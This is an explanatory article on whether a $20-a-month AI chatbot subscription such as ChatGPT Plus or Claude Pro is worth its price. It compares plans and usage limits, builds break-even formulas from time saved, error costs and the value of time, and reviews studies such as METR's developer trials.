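# Whether a $20-a-month AI subscription pays for itself

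## What does $20 a month buy that the free version does not?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count. Its main rivals are Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. Each company offers a free version of its chatbot and sells a standard subscription for individuals at about $20 a month in the United States: ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro. Whether such a subscription pays for itself depends on what it adds to the free version.

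A model is the trained AI system that produces a chatbot's replies. Each company runs several, and the more capable ones usually cost more to run. Models read and write text in tokens, small chunks that can be a whole word or part of one. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by editing files and running programs, and it can use far more tokens than a conversation does. A usage limit is a cap on how much work a plan does for its subscriber over a period of hours or a week.

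### The plans and their prices

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists Plus at $20 a month, with no annual plan. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Pro at $20 a month, or $200 for a year paid in advance, before sales tax. The plan names can confuse newcomers because "Pro" is the $20 plan at Anthropic and Google, while ChatGPT Pro starts at $100.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. It launched in the US at $8 a month, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and the price tracker Toolradar found the same price in September 2026. The table gives US prices and terms at the start of December 2026, except that the Claude rows use Anthropic's March terms and the entries for Codex on Free and Go use OpenAI's June terms. Work is OpenAI's agent for office tasks, Codex is its programming agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

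| Plan | US price a month | Models | Limits | Agents and coding tools | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | No cap on text chats; caps on files, images, voice and data analysis | Limited Codex | In some countries |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | No cap on text chats; more uploads and images than Free | Limited Codex | Possible |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol in chat | Quick replies outside the allowance; one token allowance for reasoning and agents | Work, Codex, always-on agents | None |
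| Claude Free | $0 | Fewer than Claude Pro | Lower than Claude Pro | No Claude Code | None listed |
| Claude Pro | $20, or about $17 if paid yearly | More than Claude Free | "More usage" than Free, amount unstated | Claude Code | None listed |
| Google AI Pro | About $20 | Gemini | — | — | — |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra for the hardest questions | Larger allowance than Plus | As Plus | None |
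| Claude Max | From $100 | As Claude Pro | 5 or 20 times Claude Pro | Claude Code | None listed |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | Larger than Pro 100 | As Plus | None |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100 | Largest of the Pro plans | As Plus, with a faster service called Ultrafast | None |

The free version of ChatGPT already includes a lot. Free users can search the web, upload files, have data analysed and create images, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Since October they have also been able to connect their iCloud mail and calendar and, in the United States, their bank accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Plus gives subscribers more use of most of these features, a stronger model, faster replies and priority when the service is busy.

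Some tools require a paid plan, including transcription of uploaded meeting recordings. On 2 December OpenAI also added "dots" to Plus, having offered them on more expensive plans since September. Dots are agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes examples of an agent that catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill and one that requests a refund after a television drops $300 in price. These examples are OpenAI's illustrations of what might happen and are not yet evidence of what subscribers typically save.

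For programmers, the free and paid versions differ more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Claude Code requires Claude Pro or a higher plan, while OpenAI's *Pricing* for June 2026 listed limited access to Codex on the free version, enough at least to try a coding agent before buying one.

Advertising is the other visible difference. OpenAI may show ads on the Free plan and the $8 Go plan, but it promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* to keep Plus and the plans above it ad-free.

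### What changed in August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the most obvious reason to pay for ChatGPT was the free version's usage limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the old limits. Free users could use the main model only a limited amount in each five-hour window, and that amount could vary with the market and system load. Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model.

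On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users, subject to safeguards against abuse, and a "Think" button that gives the model more time on a hard question (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). Caps on file uploads, images and other tools stayed. Free users still got GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus subscribers got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider for choosing how long it reasons.

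A person who mostly asks questions and has emails drafted no longer runs into a limit that Plus would remove. Plus still offers that person a better model, but how much more they would get done with it is a separate question. In OpenAI's own test of factual prompts in August, answers with an error were about 62% less common with Luna than with an older model, and 68% less common with Sol. The free version remains a poor fit for someone who uploads files all day or makes many images, because those uses are still capped.

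The August change also weakened the case for ChatGPT Go. More messages had been one of its main attractions, but free users now get unlimited text chats on the same model. Go still includes more uploads, more images and longer memory. As Toolradar points out, it does not include the stronger model, Sol, so a buyer who wants that needs Plus.

The free model has improved with each generation, but paying customers have continued to get one a size larger. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company began moving Plus and the more expensive plans to GPT-6 Sol for chat on 7 October, and began moving Free and Go to GPT-6 Luna the next day. Earlier accounts disagree about which model free users get, mainly because they date from different months. OpenAI's June price list had GPT-5.5 Instant, while *ChatGPT*, a guide Engadget published in August (Bonifacic, 2026), and OpenAI's FAQ on the free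 version both list GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

The gap between the free and paid versions is wider in Work and Codex. In the autumn, OpenAI released two more models there, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, to subscribers on Plus and higher plans. So the free version has been catching up mostly in conversation, while OpenAI reserves its newer agent models for people who pay.

### One allowance for chat and agents

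In late November OpenAI announced a second large change, this time to what subscribers get. Plus subscribers previously had one allowance for conversations and another for Work and Codex. Keverenge (2026) explains in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that a programmer who had used up Codex for the moment could still use ChatGPT's slower, more careful reasoning. Under the new rules, conversations, Work and Codex share one allowance, so an afternoon of coding can leave too little for a long research task in the evening.

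According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the company also now counts tokens instead of messages, and a stronger model or a more complex task generally uses more of the allowance. Quick replies, which OpenAI calls Instant chat, do not count. A subscriber who reaches the limit can wait for it to reset, or pay more than $20 that month by moving to a more expensive plan or buying credits.

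OpenAI expected that most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before, and that may well be right, since most people never come near the limit. The shared allowance was in force by 1 December, and TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* collected Plus subscribers' complaints from the first days, including one from a user who had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. People who post on Reddit about their limits are not a representative sample of subscribers, and a single anecdote cannot show how much ordinary work uses, but it does show that a demanding task can use up a $20 plan quickly.

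Nobody outside the company knows how large the allowance is. OpenAI did not give its size when it announced the merger, and Anthropic promises "more usage" without a number. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits* (2026), a news summary, relays a report by the outlet Decrypt that a Plus subscriber may get as few as five messages in five hours, depending on the task, when using Astra, OpenAI's strongest line of models, in Work or Codex. That figure is second-hand and a worst case. Even so, $20 probably does not buy a month of unbroken work by the best available agent.

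Since September, Plus has included up to three hours a day of spoken conversation, according to OpenAI. Go includes the same amount with a smaller voice model. Plans also differed in their context window, the amount of text the model can take into account in one conversation. When Go reached the United States, Willison found that OpenAI's comparison chart listed 16,000 tokens for Free, 32,000 for Go and Plus, and 128,000 for Pro. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so those numbers are useful mainly as a sign that long documents are one of the things people pay for.

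### Why a flat price suits heavy users

Software developers can also pay for the same models by the token through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, so their bill rises with every request. A subscriber pays a flat $20 a month for any number of requests up to a cap. The price per task therefore falls as they use it more, and subscribers who regularly work close to the cap get the most for their money.

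Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* describes a June 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks of the kind agents do until each plan reached its weekly cap, then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at the pay-as-you-go rate. Usage on the $200 ChatGPT plan would have cost around $14,000 a month, about 70 times the plan's price. Usage on Anthropic's top plan would have cost about $8,000, or 40 times its price.

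Tom's Guide describes the usage included in the $20 plans as worth "many times their price", and the test's other results allow a closer estimate. SemiAnalysis calculated that OpenAI starts to lose money when a subscriber uses roughly 11.4% of the allowance on one of its cheaper plans, or 5.7% on its most expensive plan. If a token costs OpenAI the same on every plan, a break-even share twice as high means the allowance is worth half as many times the plan's price. That is 35 times instead of 70, or about $700 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Anthropic's break-even shares were about 20% and 10%, which by the same reasoning makes Claude Pro's allowance worth 20 times its price, or about $400 a month. Both estimates rely on rounded figures and the assumption about token costs, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude.

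Few Plus subscribers gain $680 this way, because hardly anyone who pays $20 would otherwise have spent $700 on tokens. The pay-as-you-go rate is also a retail price, well above what the tokens cost the company, and it does not measure what the work is worth to the subscriber. The estimate is more useful for finding how much someone has to use a subscription before it becomes cheaper than paying by the token. On Plus that is about 3% of the full allowance ($20 out of $700), and on Claude Pro about 5%. Below that, a subscriber pays more per token than a developer without a subscription, though the developer does not get the app and its tools. Between roughly 3% and 11% of the Plus allowance, the subscriber saves money and the company still covers the cost of the tokens. Above that, the company is paying for part of the work.

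Light users make this possible. Tom's Guide notes that the typical subscriber stays well under the break-even share, so people who open the app a few times a week help cover the cost of those who run agents all day. For a light user, the free version is now a more relevant comparison than metered pricing, because it has offered unlimited text chats since August.

The test predates two changes. It measured coding agents when chats had a separate allowance, but reasoning in a chat now uses tokens from the same allowance as agents. OpenAI has also introduced new models since June. The June figures can't be converted into December ones without knowing the size of the shared allowance, so the $700 is best read as a figure for mid-2026.

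### The terms can change while the price stays the same

OpenAI reserves the right to change what Plus includes, and it did so in the autumn of 2026. Its description of the plan says that models and limits change over time, and that limits may depend on system load.

The clearest example of changing usage limits is OpenAI's $200 plan. On 29 September, Constantin reported that OpenAI would halve the plan's Work and Codex usage from 30 October without changing the price, while launching a new $500 plan. The day before the cut was due, OpenAI cancelled it, restored the higher allowance for subscribers already on the lower one, and doubled the allowances of the $100 and $500 plans.

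OpenAI admitted in late November that it had measured usage wrongly when it launched GPT-6.2, and that paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster now that the error was corrected (Barlow, 2026, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*). According to the company, subscribers had been getting extra usage by accident. A subscriber who had judged the plan by those first weeks would have noticed only that the same work now used more of the allowance.

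Anthropic has tried instead to take a costly model out of the flat price. In June it included its new Claude Fable 5 in subscriptions only until the 22nd and planned to charge for it by use afterwards, according to Tom's Guide. It suspended the model before that date for other reasons, so subscribers never saw how the charge would have worked.

Some changes benefit subscribers. Plus gained always-on agents in December for the same $20. The August change improved the free version instead, which made Plus a weaker purchase for some subscribers even though the plan itself stayed the same. Anyone who decided in the spring whether $20 was worth it would need to reconsider. That is easy enough with ChatGPT Plus, which OpenAI sells only by the month. Claude Pro's yearly plan saves $40 over twelve monthly payments, but the buyer commits $200 to a usage allowance of unstated size.

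## How much time must a subscription save to cover its price?

The usual way is to multiply the hours a subscriber saves each month by their hourly wage, then subtract $20. Someone who earns $30 an hour and saves two hours comes out $40 ahead. The break-even time is $20 divided by the hourly wage, which is 80 minutes a month at $15 an hour, 40 minutes at $30 and 16 minutes at $75. The median American employee earned $24.51 an hour before tax in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and would break even at 49 minutes a month, or a little over two minutes per working day.

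The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) estimated that a mid-level official would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This is a break-even figure, and the evaluation did not measure how much time Copilot actually saved on basic office tasks.

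Almost any useful tool can save the small amount of time needed to cover $20 a month. But the usual calculation doesn't account for the time the free version would save anyway, the time spent checking the output, the mistakes that go unnoticed, or the saved time that the person paying can't use.

### Counting only the extra time

Suppose someone saves five hours a month with a free chatbot and five and a half with the $20 plan. If an hour is worth $30, the extra half hour is worth $15, so the subscriber is $5 worse off than with the free version. The usual calculation shows a $145 gain because it credits the plan with all five and a half hours, worth $165.

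The work that AI creates should also be subtracted from the hours on both sides. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to hand a task to AI, adds up the effort of using the AI, checking its output and redoing the task when a check finds an error. Checking takes more effort as it goes deeper, because obvious errors turn up early and subtle ones may need a fresh calculation or an expert.

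*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with human experts on professional tasks, shows that reviewing and redoing AI work can use up most of the time it saves. The experts needed 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 finished a draft in roughly 4.5 minutes. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a draft, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes per task instead of nearly 400.

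That assumption is pessimistic about the AI, since graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker than the human version. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-5, so fewer drafts should need redoing. Review time is harder to remove. Even if every draft were usable, 109 minutes of review would limit the expert to working about 3.6 times faster.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Americans from May 2025. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Some of those who didn't check said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. People who don't check save more time on each task but miss more mistakes.

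### What a missed mistake costs

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two hypothetical analysts who use AI to write the same one-page brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes than the first but sends out two wrong figures, and whether the extra time saved was worth it depends on how much harm the errors do later.

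Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, so AI is worth using only if fixing an error takes less than ten hours.

The same calculation can be applied to a real experiment, in which management consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4, a much older model than today's, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo, which seems unlikely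 for advice to a paying client.

In OpenAI's August test, answers with an error were about a sixth less common with the Plus model than with the free one, so a subscriber who checks as carefully as before should miss fewer errors. But a better model is also a reason to check less, and Lijo calculates how much less. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten to fix it, and 600 to deal with it later if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 / (600 − 10)). Above that threshold, the best amount of checking leaves about 0.85% of drafts with a missed error, however good the model is. For someone who checks this way, a better model saves time but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors per task.

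That requires knowing how often the model is wrong, which is hard to find out. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below the threshold in this example, a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Trusting the model too early can let expensive errors through. Lijo had one AI model review another's drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained an error, instead of the true 30%, it skipped most of its checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it missed none. That experiment used AI reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people would make the same mistake.

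Some evidence suggests that people adjust too little to the errors they see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI diagram tool that failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the failure rates had carried over to their own attempts, the expected reward would have fallen from 45 cents to 25, but the bids fell by only six cents. The average bids were also below the expected reward in all three groups, so the participants were not simply overconfident in the tool.

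A subscriber who counts only their own time would leave out the time colleagues spend dealing with any poor AI-made work they are sent. BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025 about such work, which BetterUp calls "workslop". Respondents estimated that they spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes dealing with each case.

### The fuller calculation

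With these corrections, the sum becomes:

**monthly net gain = v × k × (S_paid − S_free) − E − 20**

Here v is the value of an hour in dollars, and S_paid and S_free are the net hours saved each month with the $20 plan and with the best free version. The share kept, k, is the part of the saved time that the person who pays can turn to their own use, from 0 to 1. E is the expected extra cost in dollars of undetected errors from relying on the paid plan more. Setting the net gain to zero and solving for the extra hours gives the break-even time:

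**break-even time = (20 + E) / (v × k)**

The share of saved time that someone keeps, k, depends mostly on how they work. A freelancer who charges a fixed fee per project keeps all of it, so k is 1. If an employee's manager fills every free hour with more work, k is 0, and no amount of saved time covers the price unless the extra output brings a raise or a bonus.

An estimate of E is the number of extra missed errors times what each one costs. Suppose the paid plan leads someone to hand over 20 more tasks a month, one in 100 of them goes out with an error they would otherwise have avoided, and an error costs $50. Then E is 20 × 0.01 × $50, or $10 a month. That is an average, since most months would have no such error. Rare, serious errors can make up most of E. Expert graders in *GDPval* judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice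 to commit fraud. One mistake of that kind could cost more than years of subscription fees. E can also be negative, if the better model makes fewer mistakes and the subscriber checks just as carefully.

S already includes the time subscribers spend fixing the errors they do find, so E should not include it. Lijo replaced an earlier measure partly because that measure made this mistake, adding the time spent redoing work to completion times that already included it.

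Someone who values an hour at $30 must save 40 minutes a month to cover the $20 price, or 80 minutes if they keep half of the saved time. If E is $10, they must save another 40 minutes, for a total of two hours. The table shows how much more time the $20 plan must save each month than the free version, at different values of an hour.

| Value of an hour | All time kept, no error cost | Half kept, no error cost | Half kept, E = $10 | A quarter kept, E = $10 |
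|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min | 4 h | 8 h |
| $24.51 (median US wage) | 49 min | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 4 h 54 min |
| $30 | 40 min | 1 h 20 min | 2 h | 4 h |
| $75 | 16 min | 32 min | 48 min | 1 h 36 min |

Even under the least favourable assumptions in the table, the plan is cheap for someone who values an hour at $75. Under the same assumptions, someone who values an hour at $15 would need it to save a full working day more each month than the free version does to cover its price.

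### What an hour is worth outside paid work

A person's wage is a good value for v if they can sell the time they save, as a freelancer with clients waiting can. Most employees can't sell a spare half hour, and people who use a chatbot at home may not want to. Economists often estimate the value of free time from the choices people make between time and money, an approach called revealed preference.

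*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest studies of this kind. The ride company Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times that its app showed to 3.7 million customers in 13 American cities, over 14.8 million sessions. A 10% higher price cut ride requests by about 5.9%, while a 10% longer wait cut them by about 0.43%. A 10% longer wait therefore put off about as many riders as a 0.73% higher price.

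UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* reports an average wait of 3.08 minutes and an average price of $13.83. Applying that ratio to these averages, a 1% longer wait is about 1.8 seconds, and a 0.073% higher price is about one cent. At that rate, an hour is worth just under $20, close to the study's estimate of $19.38 in 2015 dollars. That was about 75% of the mean after-tax wage, or roughly all of the median after-tax wage. US government agencies usually value travel time at only a third to a half of the wage.

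Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, got a lower figure by studying a different choice. They advertised real temporary work-from-home jobs and asked applicants to choose between two that were identical except for pay and a five-hour difference in the working week. For example, a 25-hour job at $18 an hour pays the same per week as a 30-hour job at $15, so an applicant who prefers the shorter job puts some value on the five free hours. The researchers randomly varied the pay for those hours to measure how much applicants needed to give them up. Unemployed applicants valued the time that a full-time job would take at 58% of the pre-tax wage they could expect to earn.

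The two studies looked at people in very different situations. Most of the job applicants were women, and the 58% figure comes from those without a job, while many Lyft riders were in a hurry. Riders valued time 50% more at rush hour than off-peak, and applicants valued each additional hour more as the working week got longer. So a busy person should probably use a higher v than someone with plenty of free time. Goldszmidt and colleagues also found that riders valued each minute more when the wait was longer. A chatbot often saves a few minutes at a time, and those may be worth less than the same total in one block, although a study of waiting for cars isn't enough evidence to establish that.

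If an hour is worth 58% of the median US wage, or about $14, the break-even time in the simple calculation rises from 49 minutes to 84. That doesn't allow for errors or for time the subscriber can't keep. Using the Lyft ratio would give a figure between the two. Wages may also be a poor guide to the value of some self-employed people's time. *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, a study of farming households in western Kenya, suggests using 60% of the market wage as a rule of thumb.

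### How tax changes the sum

An employee pays for the subscription out of taxed income, so if they use a saved hour for paid overtime, only the after-tax pay counts toward the price. The relevant rate is the one on the next dollar earned, including social security contributions and lost cash benefits, which the OECD's *Taxing Wages* calls the net personal marginal tax rate. At an illustrative rate of 30%, an hour at $30 leaves $21, and the break-even time rises from 40 minutes to 57. This adjustment doesn't apply to an hour spent resting, because leisure isn't taxed.

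American employees generally can't deduct the subscription from their taxable income, even if they use it only for work. According to the University of Illinois Tax School, the 2025 tax act permanently ended the deduction for unreimbursed work expenses, with an exception for educators starting in 2026. TaxSlayer's *How Can I Deduct My Job Related Expenses* lists professional subscriptions among the costs employees can't deduct and suggests asking the employer to reimburse them, which would reduce the employee's price to zero.

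Self-employed people can still deduct business expenses. At the same assumed tax rate of 30%, a $20 subscription costs them $14 after tax and an hour of work paid at $30 leaves them $21, so the break-even time is again 40 minutes.

### Money saved and benefits other than time

A subscription can also replace something the subscriber already pays for. If the meeting transcription in ChatGPT Plus lets someone cancel a $12 transcription service, for example, the saved time has to cover $12 less. In the two-hour example above, the break-even time falls to 72 minutes ($18 divided by $15 an hour).

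Extra income counts in the same way, after tax, if the free version would not have brought it in. Income from a client won with a better proposal is a separate gain. Money earned by working during the saved hours is already in the formula through v and k, so adding it would count it twice.

Some benefits have no obvious price. Lijo cites a study in which doctors took about two minutes longer per case with AI but scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning. Measured only by time, that would be a loss. Other people may enjoy using the better model or learn more from it. One way to include such benefits is to estimate how much the subscriber would pay each month for them alone, beyond what the free version offers, and subtract that from the price as well. If someone would pay $20 or more for those benefits and expects no extra cost from errors, the plan doesn't need to save any time.

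## How are time savings measured, and how far can users' own estimates be trusted?

The formula for the monthly net gain depends on S, the net hours saved, which nobody can observe directly. A person does a task once, with or without AI, so the time it would have taken the other way is always an estimate. Researchers estimate it in several ways, and for programmers alone the results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speedup. Nearly all the studies compare using AI with not using it, so even a good one usually measures a larger gain than a user would get by paying for AI instead of using a free version.

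### Timing people on set tasks

A randomised trial assigns AI to people or tasks by chance, so the groups differ only in whether they have AI. If everyone does the same task, researchers can also judge all the results by one standard. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, freelance developers finished a small self-contained task 56% faster with it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated their own gain at about 35%, so users don't always overestimate how much time AI saves them.

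The weakness of this method is that the task has to fit into one session, need no background knowledge and have a clear right answer, and AI tends to do well on tasks like that.

People can greatly overestimate how much time AI saves on very small tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take under five minutes by hand, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. In one study, some participants only predicted how long the tasks would take, while others were randomly assigned to do them with or without a chatbot. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It actually saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier half of the tasks it added ten seconds. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average.

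People predicted their time by hand fairly accurately, expecting 99 seconds and taking 94, but with AI they expected 43 seconds and took 86. In another of the studies, a little practice didn't help. People who had to start with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand, and they were more likely to believe it was faster.

### METR's trial of early 2025

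METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial based on people's real work, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Each had contributed to a large, well-known project, and the average length of involvement was five years.

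The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the list came before the toss, nobody could make AI look good by adding easy tasks afterwards. When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each finished task became a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before the project accepts, or "merges", it. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and included corrections made after that review in the time it measured.

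The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Those 136 tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

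So a task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes by hand took about 119 with AI, but the developer thought it had taken about 80. Someone with ten hours of such work a month, valued at $30 an hour, would believe that AI saved them two hours and left them $40 ahead after paying for a $20 plan, when it actually took them an extra 1.9 hours and left them $77 behind.

The task times came from the developers' own records. Where METR could compare those records with screen recordings, the records showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings 25%. The developers knew how long each task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, or how tasks done with and without AI compared on average.

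There is some support for five of the 20 possible explanations for the slowdown examined in the paper. One is over-optimism, since nobody had to use AI and a developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, much of it with unwritten rules that weren't available to the models. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before.

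They were better at judging which tasks suited AI than whether it saved time overall. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they had expected it to help most. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which may mean that AI made the work easier or more pleasant even when it took longer.

Results from sixteen experts working in familiar code don't generalize well to other people, and the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about a subscription bought today. The gap between estimated and measured times is the more lasting finding, because a better model would not obviously make its users better at estimating.

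### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity.

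Some developers refused to join METR's study because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which the study required for half their tasks. They were probably the people who gained most from it. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If AI halves the time on five of a developer's ten tasks and saves none on the other five, and the developer submits only those other five, the trial will measure no gain.

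Some developers also failed to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

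In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger writing as TFD estimated a 6% speedup across the data METR released. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. To adjust roughly for the missing data, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean towards a high figure, but the true speedup would still be well above 20% if the withheld tasks included a few that AI cuts from 20 hours to two.

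### When an outside event takes AI away

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes some people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their work, so it doesn't need volunteers who agree to give AI up. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 to study Italian programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

According to the summary in *Beyond Code* (2025), losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on how much the programmers produced or how good it was, and less experienced programmers did better without it. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the ban was short, that not all of the programmers had been using ChatGPT, and that some may have got around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. The last two problems would make any real effect look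 smaller than it was. The data also don't record hours worked, so a programmer who took longer to do the same work would appear unaffected.

The ban, like the trials, compared having AI with not having it. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is more relevant to what a subscription adds, because it took one model away from paying subscribers.

### Surveys, and the difference between speed and value

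A survey can cheaply ask people in any job about their ordinary week. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used AI in the past week reported working 3.8% less time because of it. In a 40-hour week that is about an hour and a half, or six and a half hours a month, which at most wages is worth several times the price of a $20 plan. But the reported savings varied widely. About half of the users reported a saving near zero, some reported more than 20%, and a few reported that AI had made their work take longer.

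Users' estimates of time saved depend on which tasks they have in mind, as well as on how accurately they remember. Suppose AI cuts the time someone spends on a monthly report from three hours to two. They then spend half an hour getting AI to build an interactive chart that they would never have made by hand.

| Task | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | 3 h | 2 h |
| Interactive chart | 6 h | 30 min |
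| Total | 9 h | 2 h 30 min |

This person could truthfully say AI saved them six and a half hours, worth $195 at $30 an hour. But they worked two and a half hours with AI and would have worked only three without it, so they gained half an hour, worth $15, plus a chart they would not otherwise have made. If the chart is worth $10 to them, the total benefit is $25. Each extra like the chart inflates the estimate of time saved by adding hours the person would never have worked.

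METR (2026) uses an example to show how much the measures can differ. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI doubles the speed of the pull requests, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain in speed. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a 50% gain.

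The increase in value lies between the two. The first figure leaves out the benefit of shifting effort towards work that has become faster, and the second counts that work at the time it would have taken by hand, which the engineer wasn't willing to spend. In one simple formula that METR tries, value is the square root of documents times pull requests, and it rises by 41%. The gap between the two figures widens as the speedup grows. When AI makes pull requests five times faster instead of twice (five hours before, one hour after), the gain is 67% measured on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124%.

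METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. The ordering of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps them, and METR's own first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

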